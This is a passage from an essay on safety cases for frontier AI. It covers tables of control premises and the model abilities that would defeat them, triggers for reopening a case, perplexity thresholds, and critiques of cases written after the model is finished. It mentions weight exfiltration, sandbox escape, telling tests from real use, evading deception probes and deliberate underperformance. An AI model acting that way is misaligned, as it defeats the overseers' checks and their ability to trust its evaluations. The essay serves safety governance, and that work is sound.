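| Hardware cap on outbound data | Copying the weights over the network | Shrink a working copy below the size the developer assumed | Someone demonstrates a smaller copy, or staff add a link |
| Stored copy of the web | Attacks on outside computers during training | Find a flaw in the services that still have outside connections | A new model escapes from a copy of the environment, or staff add a service |
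| Verified partition | Tampering with other programs on the same computer | Make the hardware misbehave | The hardware changes, or someone finds a new way to cause memory errors |
| Alignment tests | Any harm the model would have to choose | Tell the tests from real use | Awareness of being tested passes a set level |
| Probes on the model's internals | The kinds of deception in the probes' training examples | Deceive people without setting off a probe | The probes miss more planted flaws, or the model has further training |

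A reviewer can also read down the third column to see which premises a single improvement in the model would defeat. A model that became better at finding software flaws would threaten the stored web, and perhaps the partition if it also learned to cause memory errors, but it would not make the outbound link faster. If one ability would defeat the premise in every row that covers a particular harm, the case has the same weakness as the invented example, however many rows it contains.

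Filling in the table takes judgement. The developer needs to replace "a set level" of awareness with a number, and should choose that number before seeing the results. Otherwise they will be tempted to decide that whatever the new model scored is still acceptable.

The table can also leave out a route that nobody thought of. OpenAI's guidelines call for a complete account of the remaining risks, but Mowshowitz worries about their reliance on lists. He thinks full compliance would be a great improvement on current practice but would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

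### When to reopen a case

The simplest trigger is a level of capability. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI applies stricter monitoring to reinforcement learning and to evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and then extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. A safety case could similarly name a reference model and expire when a new model outperforms the reference model on certain tests. This trigger works only if the new model doesn't underperform on purpose.

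For its proposed industry limits, OpenAI prefers to combine other evaluations with **perplexity**, which measures how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the words that actually come next, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

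Perplexity is convenient for setting thresholds because it is a single number, but S(c) depends on whichever ability bears on the claim. With practice, a model could become much better at escaping from sandboxes without becoming better at predicting ordinary text. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that figures from different companies are hard to compare. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because those values come from the company's internal code. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests judging safeguards by whether developers can still monitor the model, which is closer to a premise that safety cases use.

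Some events should reopen a safety case regardless of the model's measured capability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for long tasks, they saw failures that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The failures were evidence against any argument that relied on the old tests, even if the model was no more capable than expected.

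Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to count unsuccessful attempts as misalignment incidents too, including those a model abandons for strategic reasons. A blocked attempt supports the argument that safeguards will stop the model, but it contradicts the argument that the model won't try. A developer that recorded only successful breaches would miss this evidence and keep relying on both arguments.

Fixed dates are a useful backstop, but models can change between them. OpenAI had tested and rejected GPT-6.1 Astra within a month of releasing Astra, whereas Anthropic's risk reports may be six months apart. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that when a company builds a product on someone else's model, the provider may update the model without telling the company, whose safety case may then describe a model it no longer uses. They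 propose a registry that keeps each approved version of a case, so that overseers can trace what has changed.

Developers also need to say what would satisfy them that work can resume. On 30 November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If Anthropic based the decision to end or extend the delay on stated premises, such as how often its strongest model escapes from the new environment, outsiders could judge whether it had good reason to be satisfied.

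### Cases written after the model is finished

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York argue that safety cases for frontier AI share a name with those in older industries but don't use enough of the same methods. They note that Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. justify using safety cases for AI partly by pointing to their use in fields such as nuclear power. That history supports using them for AI only if developers also adopt the techniques those fields use.

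They complain that developers justify a model only after building it, and contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm. Tests, such as firing birds into an engine, are only one step. They argue that a developer that has only looked for problems in the finished model has skipped the rest. They also criticise one published framework for supporting the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyber-attack directly with evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is sufficient. A reviewer would look for hidden inability premises in that kind of argument.

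The three researchers also object to dividing a case by stages, because a decision at one stage affects the others. OpenAI's September guidelines are open to this criticism because they cover reinforcement learning but not internal use or release. The November account covers all the stages but requires a separate review at each. A bad habit could, for example, remain at release if the training reviewers relied on the sandbox to contain it and the release reviewers did not check whether it had gone.

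A badly made safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely endorses a decision already made. The alignment researcher Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

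Their criticism is easiest to act on for external limits. A company can choose a slow outbound link or a separate weight enclave before it trains anything, then design the rest of the data centre around that choice. The criticism is harder to apply to the model itself. Lee and colleagues explain that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand, so nobody can design a model to be honest in the way an engineer designs a part to withstand a certain load. For now, some of the safety argument will have to rest on tests of the finished model.

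In the September guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Six weeks later, its research jobs needed approved safety cases to run. Approval therefore shows that a case met OpenAI's current standard, which the company considers lower than the one it is aiming for.

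Feakins, Habli and Morgan also recommend that managers consider the risks of a new architecture before anyone builds it. Their example is a design that performs better but makes a model's chain of thought harder to read. Anyone starting a safety case before Astra's training would have had to consider this risk for the looped Transformer.
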